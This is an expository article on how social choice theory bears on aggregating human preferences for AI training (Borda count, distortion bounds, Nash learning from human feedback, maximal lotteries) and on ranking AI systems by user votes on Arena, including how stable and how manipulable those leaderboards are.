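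### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Arrow's theorem applies quite directly to a single prompt with at least three responses, if people rank all of them and the developer wants one overall ranking. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit then fails only the independence requirement, as it does in the colour example. This failure seems more serious in training than in an election. Voters usually know who is standing and why, whereas in training, whether green is among the options depends on random sampling from a language model.

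Dai and Fleisig describe other ways in which training differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. But a reward model must score endless combinations of prompts and responses, and each labeller sees very few of them. When rewards must be weighted sums of features, some rankings are impossible, so Arrow's requirement that any rankings be allowed no longer holds as stated. The trained system also produces a range of answers with different probabilities, so it doesn't need a single winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that maximal lotteries meet versions of Arrow's requirements adapted to random choice.

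But the need to generalise also creates problems that Arrow didn't have to consider. Halpern and colleagues list three gaps: between labelled and new responses, between the developer's prompts and users' prompts, and between the labellers and everyone else. Even a unanimous vote by labellers can hide disagreement among users. If 14% of users disagree with a judgment, 20 randomly chosen labellers will still all agree with it about 5% of the time, and real labellers are rarely a random sample.

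Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity to cover people and responses outside the training data. A developer cannot check this version directly, but can test it by collecting labels from new people on new prompts. Dai and Fleisig also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes public input into AI unworkable. Which requirements matter depends on the decision, and a developer may reasonably give up one of them.

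### The case for the Borda count

The Borda count's choice of red in the colour example can be defended, because red is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority likes and others strongly oppose. This is attractive in a system that gives many people the same answer, especially on a divisive subject.

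The Borda count can also agree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of other responses it beats for each person, counting ties as half, averaged over people. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each response.

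That condition fails when one response matters enormously to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant that learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% with high incomes and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2 units, but leaving the grant out wins 80% of the comparisons. A representative sample of customers would produce the same result. So would a gain of 2,000 units, because the labels record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly.

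Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous because it caters to the people with the most extreme ones. For example, a small group that badly wanted the assistant to spread a conspiracy theory could outweigh a large majority who mildly objected.

Critics of the Borda count also argue that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This matters more for a request for a poem than for a question about tax deadlines. The system can write a different poem for each person, so people with different tastes don't need to agree on one.

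## How much users lose when only comparisons are collected

A choice between two answers does not reveal how much the difference matters to the user. Suppose an AI system can answer a question about a painkiller in two ways. Answer A includes a long warning about taking the painkiller with a certain heart drug, and answer B leaves the warning out. One user in ten takes the heart drug. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 1 to these users and B is worth 0. The other users find B slightly easier to read, so B is worth 0.05 to them and A is worth 0. The average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.045 for B, even though nine in ten users would choose B.

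If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, B would win 90% of the comparisons. Real people choose less consistently, especially between answers they like almost equally. Suppose the heart patients pick A 99% of the time, while the other users pick B only 56% of the time. B then wins just over half of the comparisons. These choices partly reflect how much people care, but not enough for A to win. A developer who follows the majority still gives users less than half the average utility they could have had.

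### A measure of the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large this loss can be. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

This applies the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same σ as before, to one person at a time, so people can disagree. Here β measures how consistently users choose and is the same for everyone. In the previous section, β stood for how strongly training pushes a system towards high rewards. The painkiller example uses a β of 5.

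A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that users lose nothing. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users take part.

| β | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
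|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The bound comes from the shape of σ, which is steepest at zero and flattens as the gap in utility grows. At a β of 5, a gap of 0.01 raises the chance of picking the better response from 50% to about 51.25%. A gap of 1 is 100 times as large, but raises the chance only 39.5 times as much, to 99.3%. The smaller gap therefore has 2.53 times as much effect per unit of utility. As a result, forty people who would each gain 0.01 can outvote one person who would gain 1, even though their combined gain is only 0.4.

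To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority with a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and the same tiny utility for each of the others. With the right group sizes, the votes on every pair of responses split evenly, whichever response is the special one. A method can therefore only guess which one it is, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong.

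Gölz and colleagues suggest that users might pick their least favourite response over their favourite about 1% of the time. This implies a β of about 4.6 and a bound on distortion of 2.34, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". It is reasonable by the standards of voting theory, where voters always choose what they prefer. In that setting, the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows with the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion has no limit. But at a distortion of 2.34, average utility can still fall to 43% of what was possible.

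### Why more users do not help

Two populations can split their votes the same way even though a different answer has the higher average utility in each. In the first population, everyone picks answer A over answer B 55% of the time. In the second, 90% of users pick A 61% of the time, and the other 10% pick it only 1% of the time. A wins 55% of comparisons in both. But at a β of 5, A is ahead by 0.040 in average utility in the first population, and B is ahead by 0.011 in the second. If a million users each vote once, A gets about 550,000 votes in either population.

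The problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average utility, whatever the continuous relation between utility and choice.

Several votes from the same person on the same question help. If everyone in the example votes twice, a user's two votes agree 50.5% of the time in the first population and 57.0% in the second, so a developer can tell the populations apart. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of votes each user must cast on a question grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, and prove that no method can make it grow more slowly.

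One of their methods turns each user's votes into an estimate of the gap in utility. If a user picks A in w of d comparisons with B, the estimate is

(H_w − H_(d−w)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

With three votes per person, a user who picks A every time adds 1.83/β to A's lead, and a user who picks A twice adds 0.5/β. The first user counts 3.7 times as much as the second, compared with three times in a plain count of votes. With more votes per person, this extra weight for unanimity gradually recovers how strongly people feel.

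The number of votes needed grows only logarithmically, but it can start from a high level when some users are very consistent. In the second population above, this formula would still put A ahead after three votes each, and would need about 50 each to put B ahead. Aiyer and Shao also have a randomised method that usually stops after a vote or two and occasionally collects many more. In a set of simulations, it needed an average of at most 2.24 votes per user and task.

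Both methods assume that a person who sees the same pair again chooses independently each time, but people remember their first answer and tend to repeat it. Existing data also contain few repeated votes. Aiyer and Shao cite a set of 240,000 votes on chatbots from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

### Standard training and Nash learning

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as an alternative to training on a reward model's scores. The method sets up a game in which two players each choose a way of responding to a prompt, and each tries to produce a response that people prefer to the other's. The developer trains the system towards a Nash equilibrium of this game.

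*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) explains that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over responses if nothing limits how far training can move the system from the starting model. Like the maximal lotteries over systems described earlier, it wins at least half the time, on average, against any alternative. When one response beats all the others, as blue did in the example of five people and three colours, the lottery always picks it.

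Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, and the proof is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, L for the slope of σ at zero (which is 1/4), and ℓ for its average slope between 0 and β. For any two ways of responding,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y))

Let x be the equilibrium and y the way of responding with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half the time against any other way of responding, the left-hand side cannot be negative. U(y) is therefore at most L/ℓ times U(x), and this factor equals the lower bound given earlier.

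In practice, developers also limit how far training can move the system. This does not affect the proof, because both players face the same limit and the comparison is with the best system within that limit. But the limit makes a large difference for standard reward training.

| Distortion at β = 5 | No limit on drift | Drift limited |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Standard reward training | Between 3.48 and 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with β |

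Without the limit, strongly trained systems give the Borda winner. The Borda count compares this winner with the best response only indirectly, through their records against the other sampled responses. The loss from the curve can occur in both records, so the upper figure is 2.53 squared.

With the limit, comparisons against a third response can make the reward model rank two others incorrectly. Suppose the starting model writes responses a and b equally often and almost never writes c, but nearly all the collected comparisons are against c. Most users have a utility of 1 for c, 1/β for a and 0 for b. A small minority has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the other two. Because of the minority's votes, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. The limit prevents the system from learning to write c often, so training moves it towards b.

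With the group sizes that Gölz and colleagues use, the minority is 6.3% of users when β is 5, and *a* would have given three times the average utility of *b*. When β is 10, the minority is about 0.05% of users, and *a* would have given 220 times as much as *b*. If the developer chooses the two responses in each comparison together rather than independently, standard training's distortion can have no limit.

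Something like this could happen when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, as they commonly do. All these figures are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. With only two responses, Nash learning follows the majority, so it would leave out the painkiller warning just as standard training would.

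Nash learning requires only data on how often people prefer one response to another, with no information about individual users. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it still finds the maximal lottery when indifferent users choose at random. One drawback is that the developer has to solve a game instead of maximising a fixed score. Another, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), is that a small change in the mix of users can change the lottery.

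The guarantee also covers only the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group the developer lists in advance. The method lets the system respond differently to different groups, so a system that knew who took the heart drug could show the warning only to those users.

Training a separate system for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user can belong to several groups but gets only one response. Training one for every combination is impractical, since 20 groups can form more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one system on one comparison per user. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

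A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Under ordinary Nash learning, that group's own best fixed choice would have given it 28% more utility. The result is encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than the choices a chatbot faces. The developer must also know each user's groups during training and afterwards, which raises privacy questions when membership depends on something like a heart condition.

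### Choice noise as the unit of utility

The distortion bounds all assume every user has the same β. A person's choices depend on β multiplied by the gap in utility, so someone who chooses consistently may care a great deal or may just read carefully. Suppose Amina picks answer A over B 90% of the time, and Ben picks B over A 75% of the time. The gap in utility is log(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the chance of picking the preferred answer. This is 2.20/β for Amina and 1.10/β for Ben, so with a shared β her preference counts twice as much as his. But if Ben's β is half of Amina's, perhaps because he was reading in his second language, the two care equally and their preferences should cancel out.

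Using the same β for everyone therefore determines how different people's gains are compared. It measures utility in units of choice noise, so users who choose more consistently can count for more. Doubling someone's consistency has the same effect as doubling their weight, just as doubling the scale of their utility does in Harsanyi's theorem. This gives more influence to experts and less to people who are tired, hurried or unsure of the subject.

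The economist Francis Edgeworth made a similar proposal in 1881. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, and he treated these units as equal for all people. Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one a person detects 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a gap of 1.10/β, or 0.22 when β is 5. Using one β for everyone therefore means assuming that everyone's just-noticeable differences are worth the same. This is hard to believe in general. A wine expert can tell apart many wines that taste the same to a casual drinker, but it doesn't follow that the expert enjoys a good bottle more.

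Dropping the assumption of a shared β would be worse for anyone who wants to maximise average utility. If each user had a separate, unknown β, even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the relative sizes of the gaps between each user's own utilities. Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still applies to such information. A shared β is probably best seen as a convention of the sort List defends, an observable stand-in that applies the same rule to everyone. A developer could partly check it by measuring how consistently different groups choose when one answer contains an obvious error.

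The size of β, which measures how consistently people choose the response they value more, matters as well as whether people share it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. One type has rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other has rewards of 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. Standard training ranks the first response above the second, but if everyone becomes half as consistent and their rewards stay the same, it ranks the second above the first. Noisier choices can bring the ranking closer to average utility because σ, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, is nearly linear when those differences are scaled down. However, the developer then needs more votes to estimate the ranking reliably.

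### Averaging rewards across types of user

Shirali and colleagues also ask which ways of combining the rewards of different user types make sense when the rewards come from comparisons. Adding the same constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices, so nobody can learn the constant from the data. They prove that, under weak conditions, a rule that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the data must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant (an affine rule). They recommend weighting each type by its number of users.

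The result excludes maximin, and the painkiller example illustrates why. Suppose the system can show the warning at random in some fraction of answers. Under maximin, it shows the warning in 4.8% of answers, which gives both groups an average utility of 0.048. Now suppose we add 0.9 to both of the majority's utilities, so that A is worth 0.9 to them and B is worth 0.95. Every user makes the same choices as before, but under maximin the system now shows the warning in 90.5% of answers. Under the weighted sum, it always shows the warning in both cases.

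However, the theorem defines each type's reward by the log-odds of its choices, so rewards are again measured in units of choice noise. If the units were as uncertain as the constants, the weighted sum would fail the same test, because doubling one type's rewards can change which response has the highest total. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the rule is ultimately a social question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

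Finding the average reward requires some information about who gave each label. Shirali and colleagues study this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also follows the Borda count. If developers know which pairs of labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct DPO for that disagreement. An exact method requires a label from every type of user on every pair of responses, and uses only the pairs where all types agree.

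Unanimous labels are enough, as an example with three equally common types of user shows. If the types pick A over B 90%, 30% and 30% of the time, pooling their labels gives a tie. But all three pick A 8.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) and all three pick B 4.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7), so A leads among the unanimous cases. Multiplying probabilities adds up the log-odds, so this lead reflects the sum of the three types' rewards, in which the first type's strong preference for A outweighs the other two types' weaker preferences for B. The method discards the other 87% of the data, however, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every exact method of this direct kind must discard all cases of disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding this data, but requires training and storing more models.

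The researchers tested the exact method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on chatbot conversations with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest, and the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew every simulated user's type and could redraw the labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Real people would not tolerate being asked to relabel pairs in this way.

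Survey data suggest that the choice between the Borda count and the average reward also matters in practice. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treated the four possible answers as options and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the second-least enthusiastic answer first, although no group liked it best. The average reward ranked "not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite, first.

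### Raising the lowest group's reward

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities that an average can override. Gölz and colleagues describe the general approach as sorting users into clusters with similar preferences, fitting a reward model to each cluster, and training the system to make the lowest cluster's reward as high as possible.

Clustering users requires several labels from each one, because a single anonymous comparison is not enough to place anyone in a cluster. The developer also has to train several reward models, and a very small cluster can determine the result.

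A common zero is harder to establish, and "lowest" has no clear meaning without one. A developer could set each cluster's zero at the starting model's responses and maximise the smallest improvement. In the painkiller example, this would keep whichever answer the starting model gave, since any change makes one group worse off. A common zero would have to come from outside the comparisons, such as by asking people whether an answer met their needs.

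### Voting over whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to combine users' preferences without assuming that their rewards share units or a zero point. They consider a system that acts repeatedly, and treat every possible policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) as a candidate in an election. There are infinitely many policies, so users cannot list them in order. The paper represents each policy as a point in a geometric shape. The point's coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. A user's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the user likes less. Multiplying a user's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves these scores unchanged.

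The Borda version of this election picks the policy with the highest average score, while the max-quantile version picks the policy with the highest minimum score. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every user likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, and that no higher share can be guaranteed in general.

Researchers compared several rules in a simulation in which a system can inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. In one version, each of five simulated agents cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random number. They then scored each agent on a scale from its worst possible result to its best. On the Gini index, which measures inequality, 0 means all five did equally well.

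| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of the agents' results |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The rule that maximised total reward almost ignored one agent, and raising the lowest reward helped only partly, because both rules treated the random multipliers as meaningful. However, the test favours the voting rules, because the multipliers were meaningless by design and the evaluation also removes them by scoring each agent on a scale from its own worst result to its own best. If the multipliers had reflected what each agent stood to lose, a rule that ignored them would have discarded the most important information.

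These rules also require much more information than a few clicks provide. The developer has to know each user's full reward function, apart from its unit and zero. The developer also has to estimate volumes, which the researchers did by sampling 500,000 random policies in a simulation with 243 possible situations, far fewer than a language model faces. The volumes also depend on how the developer describes the available actions, so listing one action twice under different names can change the scores, much as near-copies of a response change the Borda count.

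A rule that ignores everyone's scale cannot distinguish a serious need from a slight preference. For the painkiller question, the Borda version would leave out the warning every time, and the max-quantile version would include it in half the answers.

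## Ranking systems by users' votes

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, ranks AI systems by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Arena reports more than 10 million users a month and more than 82 million votes in total. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses the site.

Votes can rank systems very differently from benchmarks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index but came seventh on Arena's overall list. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 at 1,503. These are Elo ratings, so a 24-point lead implies voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Fable's about 53% of the time.

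### From blind votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed systems, and votes on them. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the names appear only after the vote, and that the website draws a new pair each time. Votes on named systems don't count. The company then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as developers do for reward models, but scores whole systems instead of single responses.

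According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the website may show new and leading systems more often, and the fit corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the chance of that pair of systems coming up. A pair that appears four times as often as another therefore has no more influence in total. As with reward models, the ranking then follows the Borda count, so it depends on which systems are on the list.

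Arena retires systems when newer or cheaper ones replace them. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing an influential system can reorder many of the others.

Arena also publishes a margin of error for each score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for early September 2026 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507, plus or minus 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505, plus or minus 4. Arena ranked them first and second, but their ranges overlap almost completely. Arena therefore reports a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places that fit all the systems' margins of error. It treats two systems as tied if their spreads overlap.

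### Who decides the result

Arena's rankings give weight to each vote rather than each person, as reward model training does with labels, and people can vote as often as they like. Voters choose to take part and write their own prompts. Arena describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but mentions no attempt to make their votes match any wider population. Its correction for how often pairs of models appear does not adjust for who takes part.

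Arena can also change the weights by changing where it collects votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of ordinary chats with one system into comparisons between two. Arena began counting these votes in May. The extra votes make the scores more precise, but they come from longer and harder prompts that more often involve coding.

Suppose one system wins 60% of its coding comparisons with a rival and 45% of the others. If coding makes up 30% of the votes, the system wins 49.5% overall and ranks below the rival. If coding makes up 40%, it wins 51% and ranks above the rival, even though its win rates on coding and on other tasks haven't changed.

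The new votes also favoured the answer on the left, and systems from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to remove both effects. The first correction should be uncontroversial, but the second is less clearly justified, because a user may have good reason to prefer an answer that continues in the same style. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, can adjust for the style of an answer in a similar way. Each adjustment requires deciding which preferences should count.

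### Identical totals, different voters

Even with the right voters, vote totals for each pair of systems can hide a large group that disagrees with everyone else. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six systems, a to f, and two possible populations.

| Population | Share of users | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | abcdef |
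| Divided | 40% | fedcba |
| Mixed | 10% for each order | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, 60% of users prefer the system with the earlier letter in every pair. Any method that uses only these totals must treat the two populations alike. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the systems a, b, c, d, e, f in both cases.

Suppose each user tries the top three systems on the leaderboard and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite, because half like system a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best. In the divided population, the top three are the systems that 40% of users like least, and those users' favourite is at the bottom of the leaderboard.

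Haghtalab and colleagues propose a requirement called local stability to prevent this. A list of k systems is locally stable if, for every system left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that system to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k systems pass this test for every k. In the divided population, the ranking fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c. Moving f to third place fixes this.

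To find a stable list, their algorithm fills about half the places with systems that suit as many users as possible. It then fills about half of the remaining places for the users whom the first choices served badly, and repeats this until the list is full. Each round should leave at most about a quarter of the remaining users badly served. A separate procedure builds a full ranking by making lists of one, two, four, eight systems and so on, then joining them without repeats.

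The algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that at most about 16/k of users prefer any one excluded system to the whole list of k systems. Each user has to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. The guarantee is mathematically proven but weak, because 16/k is 100% or more for any list of up to 16 systems, so it guarantees nothing about a top ten. For the full ranking, the 16 becomes about 64.

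The algorithm did much better than this in a simulation based on LMArena data. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked systems and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and simulated a group of users for each category. Users' rankings in each group varied around the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category. When the variation was small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. When the variation was larger, it failed only for the top five. The algorithm's rankings passed at every length, as did those from a simpler version that adds one system at a time.

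This shows that the problem can arise with realistic differences between topics, but not that 20% or 25% of Arena's users are badly served. Each simulated user belongs to one category, while a real person may ask for both code and recipes. Haghtalab and colleagues could not run the algorithm on the existing votes, because the algorithm chooses each user's next comparison based on earlier answers.

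### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing several rankings. They used Arena data with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 systems and 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking to all the votes and 388 others to groups of at least 50 votes, such as prompts in German or coding prompts in English. They then looked for a small set of rankings (a "portfolio") that together would fit nearly all the votes.

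A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the system that won the vote at least a certain chance of winning, apparently 65% for the main result. The global ranking covers 21% of the votes. A portfolio of five rankings covers more than 96%, counting each vote that at least one of the five covers. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

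The figures don't support that conclusion, because a ranking can be accurate and still cover few votes. If 60% of people prefer one system to another, a ranking that correctly predicts 60% covers none of their votes at the 65% threshold. Using several rankings can also raise coverage even when people vote at random. A ranking with large gaps between the systems and the same ranking upside down together cover every vote, because one of the two confidently predicts whichever system wins.

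The five rankings in the study come from real groups of votes, so they are not simply opposites. But Moondra and colleagues measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings, and some of the groups were tiny. In a group of 50 votes, each of 52 systems appears fewer than two times on average. For creative writing in Italian, voters preferred a version of Llama 4 to a version of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's o3 to a version of Amazon's Nova. Nobody compared a system from one pair with a system from the other, but the fitted ranking still orders all four.

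The data don't identify voters, so the researchers treat each vote as a separate user. They cannot tell whether two conflicting votes came from people with different tastes or from one person with two different prompts. They also propose a portfolio of six systems, which they estimate covers twice as many votes as the global top six. However, that estimate relies on guessing how voters would rank systems they never saw.

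There is better evidence that language matters. Scores were much further apart within language groups than within random groups of votes, which suggests that people who write in the same language agree more with each other. This comparison is fair only if the random groups were about as small as the language groups, because small samples produce extreme scores by chance. Grok 4 was among the global top five but came last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. A drop that large is worth checking with more votes.

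### Protecting the worst-served group

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* also divides voters by language, but looks for one mixture of systems that does reasonably well for every group. A maximal lottery is a mixture that no rival beats on average across all votes, but it can still do badly in one group.

The paper uses three systems and two groups of voters to illustrate this and how sensitive the lottery is to the mix of voters. The table shows how often the first-named system wins.

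| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 against system 2 | 80% | 80% |
| System 2 against system 3 | 80% | 80% |
| System 1 against system 3 | 80% | 20% |

If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, system 1 beats both rivals and the maximal lottery always picks it. If they cast 49%, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery picks system 1 and system 3 each almost half the time.

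A robust lottery instead maximises the lowest win rate that any group could give it against any rival. If the groups can have any share of the vote, the lottery in this example picks system 1 two-thirds of the time and system 2 one-third of the time.

| Choice | Lowest win rate with English speakers | Lowest win rate with Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always system 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

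English speakers lose ten points and Spanish speakers gain twenty. No choice can guarantee more than 50%, because the rival could be the same mixture. An evaluator who finds this too cautious can limit how far the groups' shares may move from those in the data. If the shares can't move at all, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery.

The researchers tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes about 23 systems, with prompts in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one chose among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between overall win rates on the original and held-back votes also fell, from about six percentage points to two. The same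 approach helped the worst-served group on HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records details about voters, including their ethnic group.

The results on held-back votes are good evidence that the languages differ in some useful way. The differences on particular pairs are much less certain. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, the English majority favoured Opus, while the Chinese, Russian and Polish majorities favoured Gemini. But those three majorities came from five, ten and 17 votes respectively. If all 253 pairs of systems were evenly matched in every language, all three smaller groups would still disagree with the English majority on about 32 pairs by chance.

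### How few votes can change the leader

Oyarhoseini and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to change to put a different system first. They estimated how much each vote affected the scores, changed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking.

| Data | Total results | Reversals needed | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on chatbots | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
| Arena votes on systems that handle images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 |
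| MT-Bench, a smaller set of human judgments | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 |

These numbers depend heavily on how close the top two were. Three reversals can change the leader among chatbots because two systems were almost level, so readers shouldn't care much which of them comes first. Basketball rankings are just as sensitive by this measure, and people don't consider them worthless. Random changes barely affected the order. Moving the new leader's margin of error entirely above the old leader's took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets changing at most 5% of the results was still enough.

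Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. A cheat usually cannot reverse or remove other people's votes but can add new ones, and adding nine well-chosen votes was enough to change which chatbot ranked first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found ways to promote or demote a particular system with fewer votes than earlier methods needed. Arena's blind comparisons make this harder, because a cheat has to recognise the systems from their answers. With 64 systems and equally likely pairs, any given system would also appear in only one comparison in 32. A company with many automated accounts could get past both obstacles.

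Developers can also influence the ranking within the rules. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions of a system under code names and shares the results with them privately. Each version needs at least 1,000 votes, which gives its score a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, chance alone would put the highest-scoring one about 17 points above their average. In November 2026, 17 extra points would have moved Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh place into a tie for second.

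Arena's main safeguard is to label such scores as preliminary until the released system has collected enough new votes. Those votes should remove most of the points gained by luck. But developers can still choose the version that Arena's voters really like best, even if other users would prefer another one.

Arena also has a financial interest in its relations with developers, because the customers for its evaluations include companies whose systems it ranks. Evaluation sales bring in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the votes it doesn't release.

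### One ranking or several

Several rankings are usually better than one for someone choosing a system for their own use. A person who writes code in Polish can look at the results for Polish and for coding, try two or three systems, and keep whichever works best. A wrong guess wastes a few minutes. A list that includes something for every large group also makes it more likely that everyone finds a system they like.

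These methods are less helpful to a company that has to buy one system for all its staff. Local stability allows any system in first place, because the limit is 100% of users when k equals 1. A portfolio of five rankings can have five different leaders. Under a robust lottery, the company could have to buy four systems and assign them at random, but if it knows which language each person uses, it can do better by choosing separately for each language. In the example with three systems, giving English speakers system 1 and Spanish speakers an equal mixture of all three would guarantee both groups 50% instead of 40%.

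If the company must pick a single system, it can combine the win rates for each group using weights it has chosen for a reason, such as each group's share of its staff. A regulator could do the same with the whole population, but some groups would have too few votes. Confirming a lead of 24 points, the gap between first and seventh place in November, takes about 800 votes between those two systems. The 2,565 Chinese votes in the test of robust lotteries come to about ten for each pair of systems.

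When a group has few votes, researchers can borrow information from similar groups. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings for a whole language family are often useful for languages with fewer than 50 votes. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the set of winners for any combination of prompt, task, language and user group. Their method predicts which system would win comparisons that nobody has made, and uses the actual votes to correct for errors in those predictions. Both approaches reduce noise by assuming that similar groups have similar preferences. A ranking for the Niger-Congo family could therefore mislead Swahili speakers if most of its votes came from Yoruba speakers.

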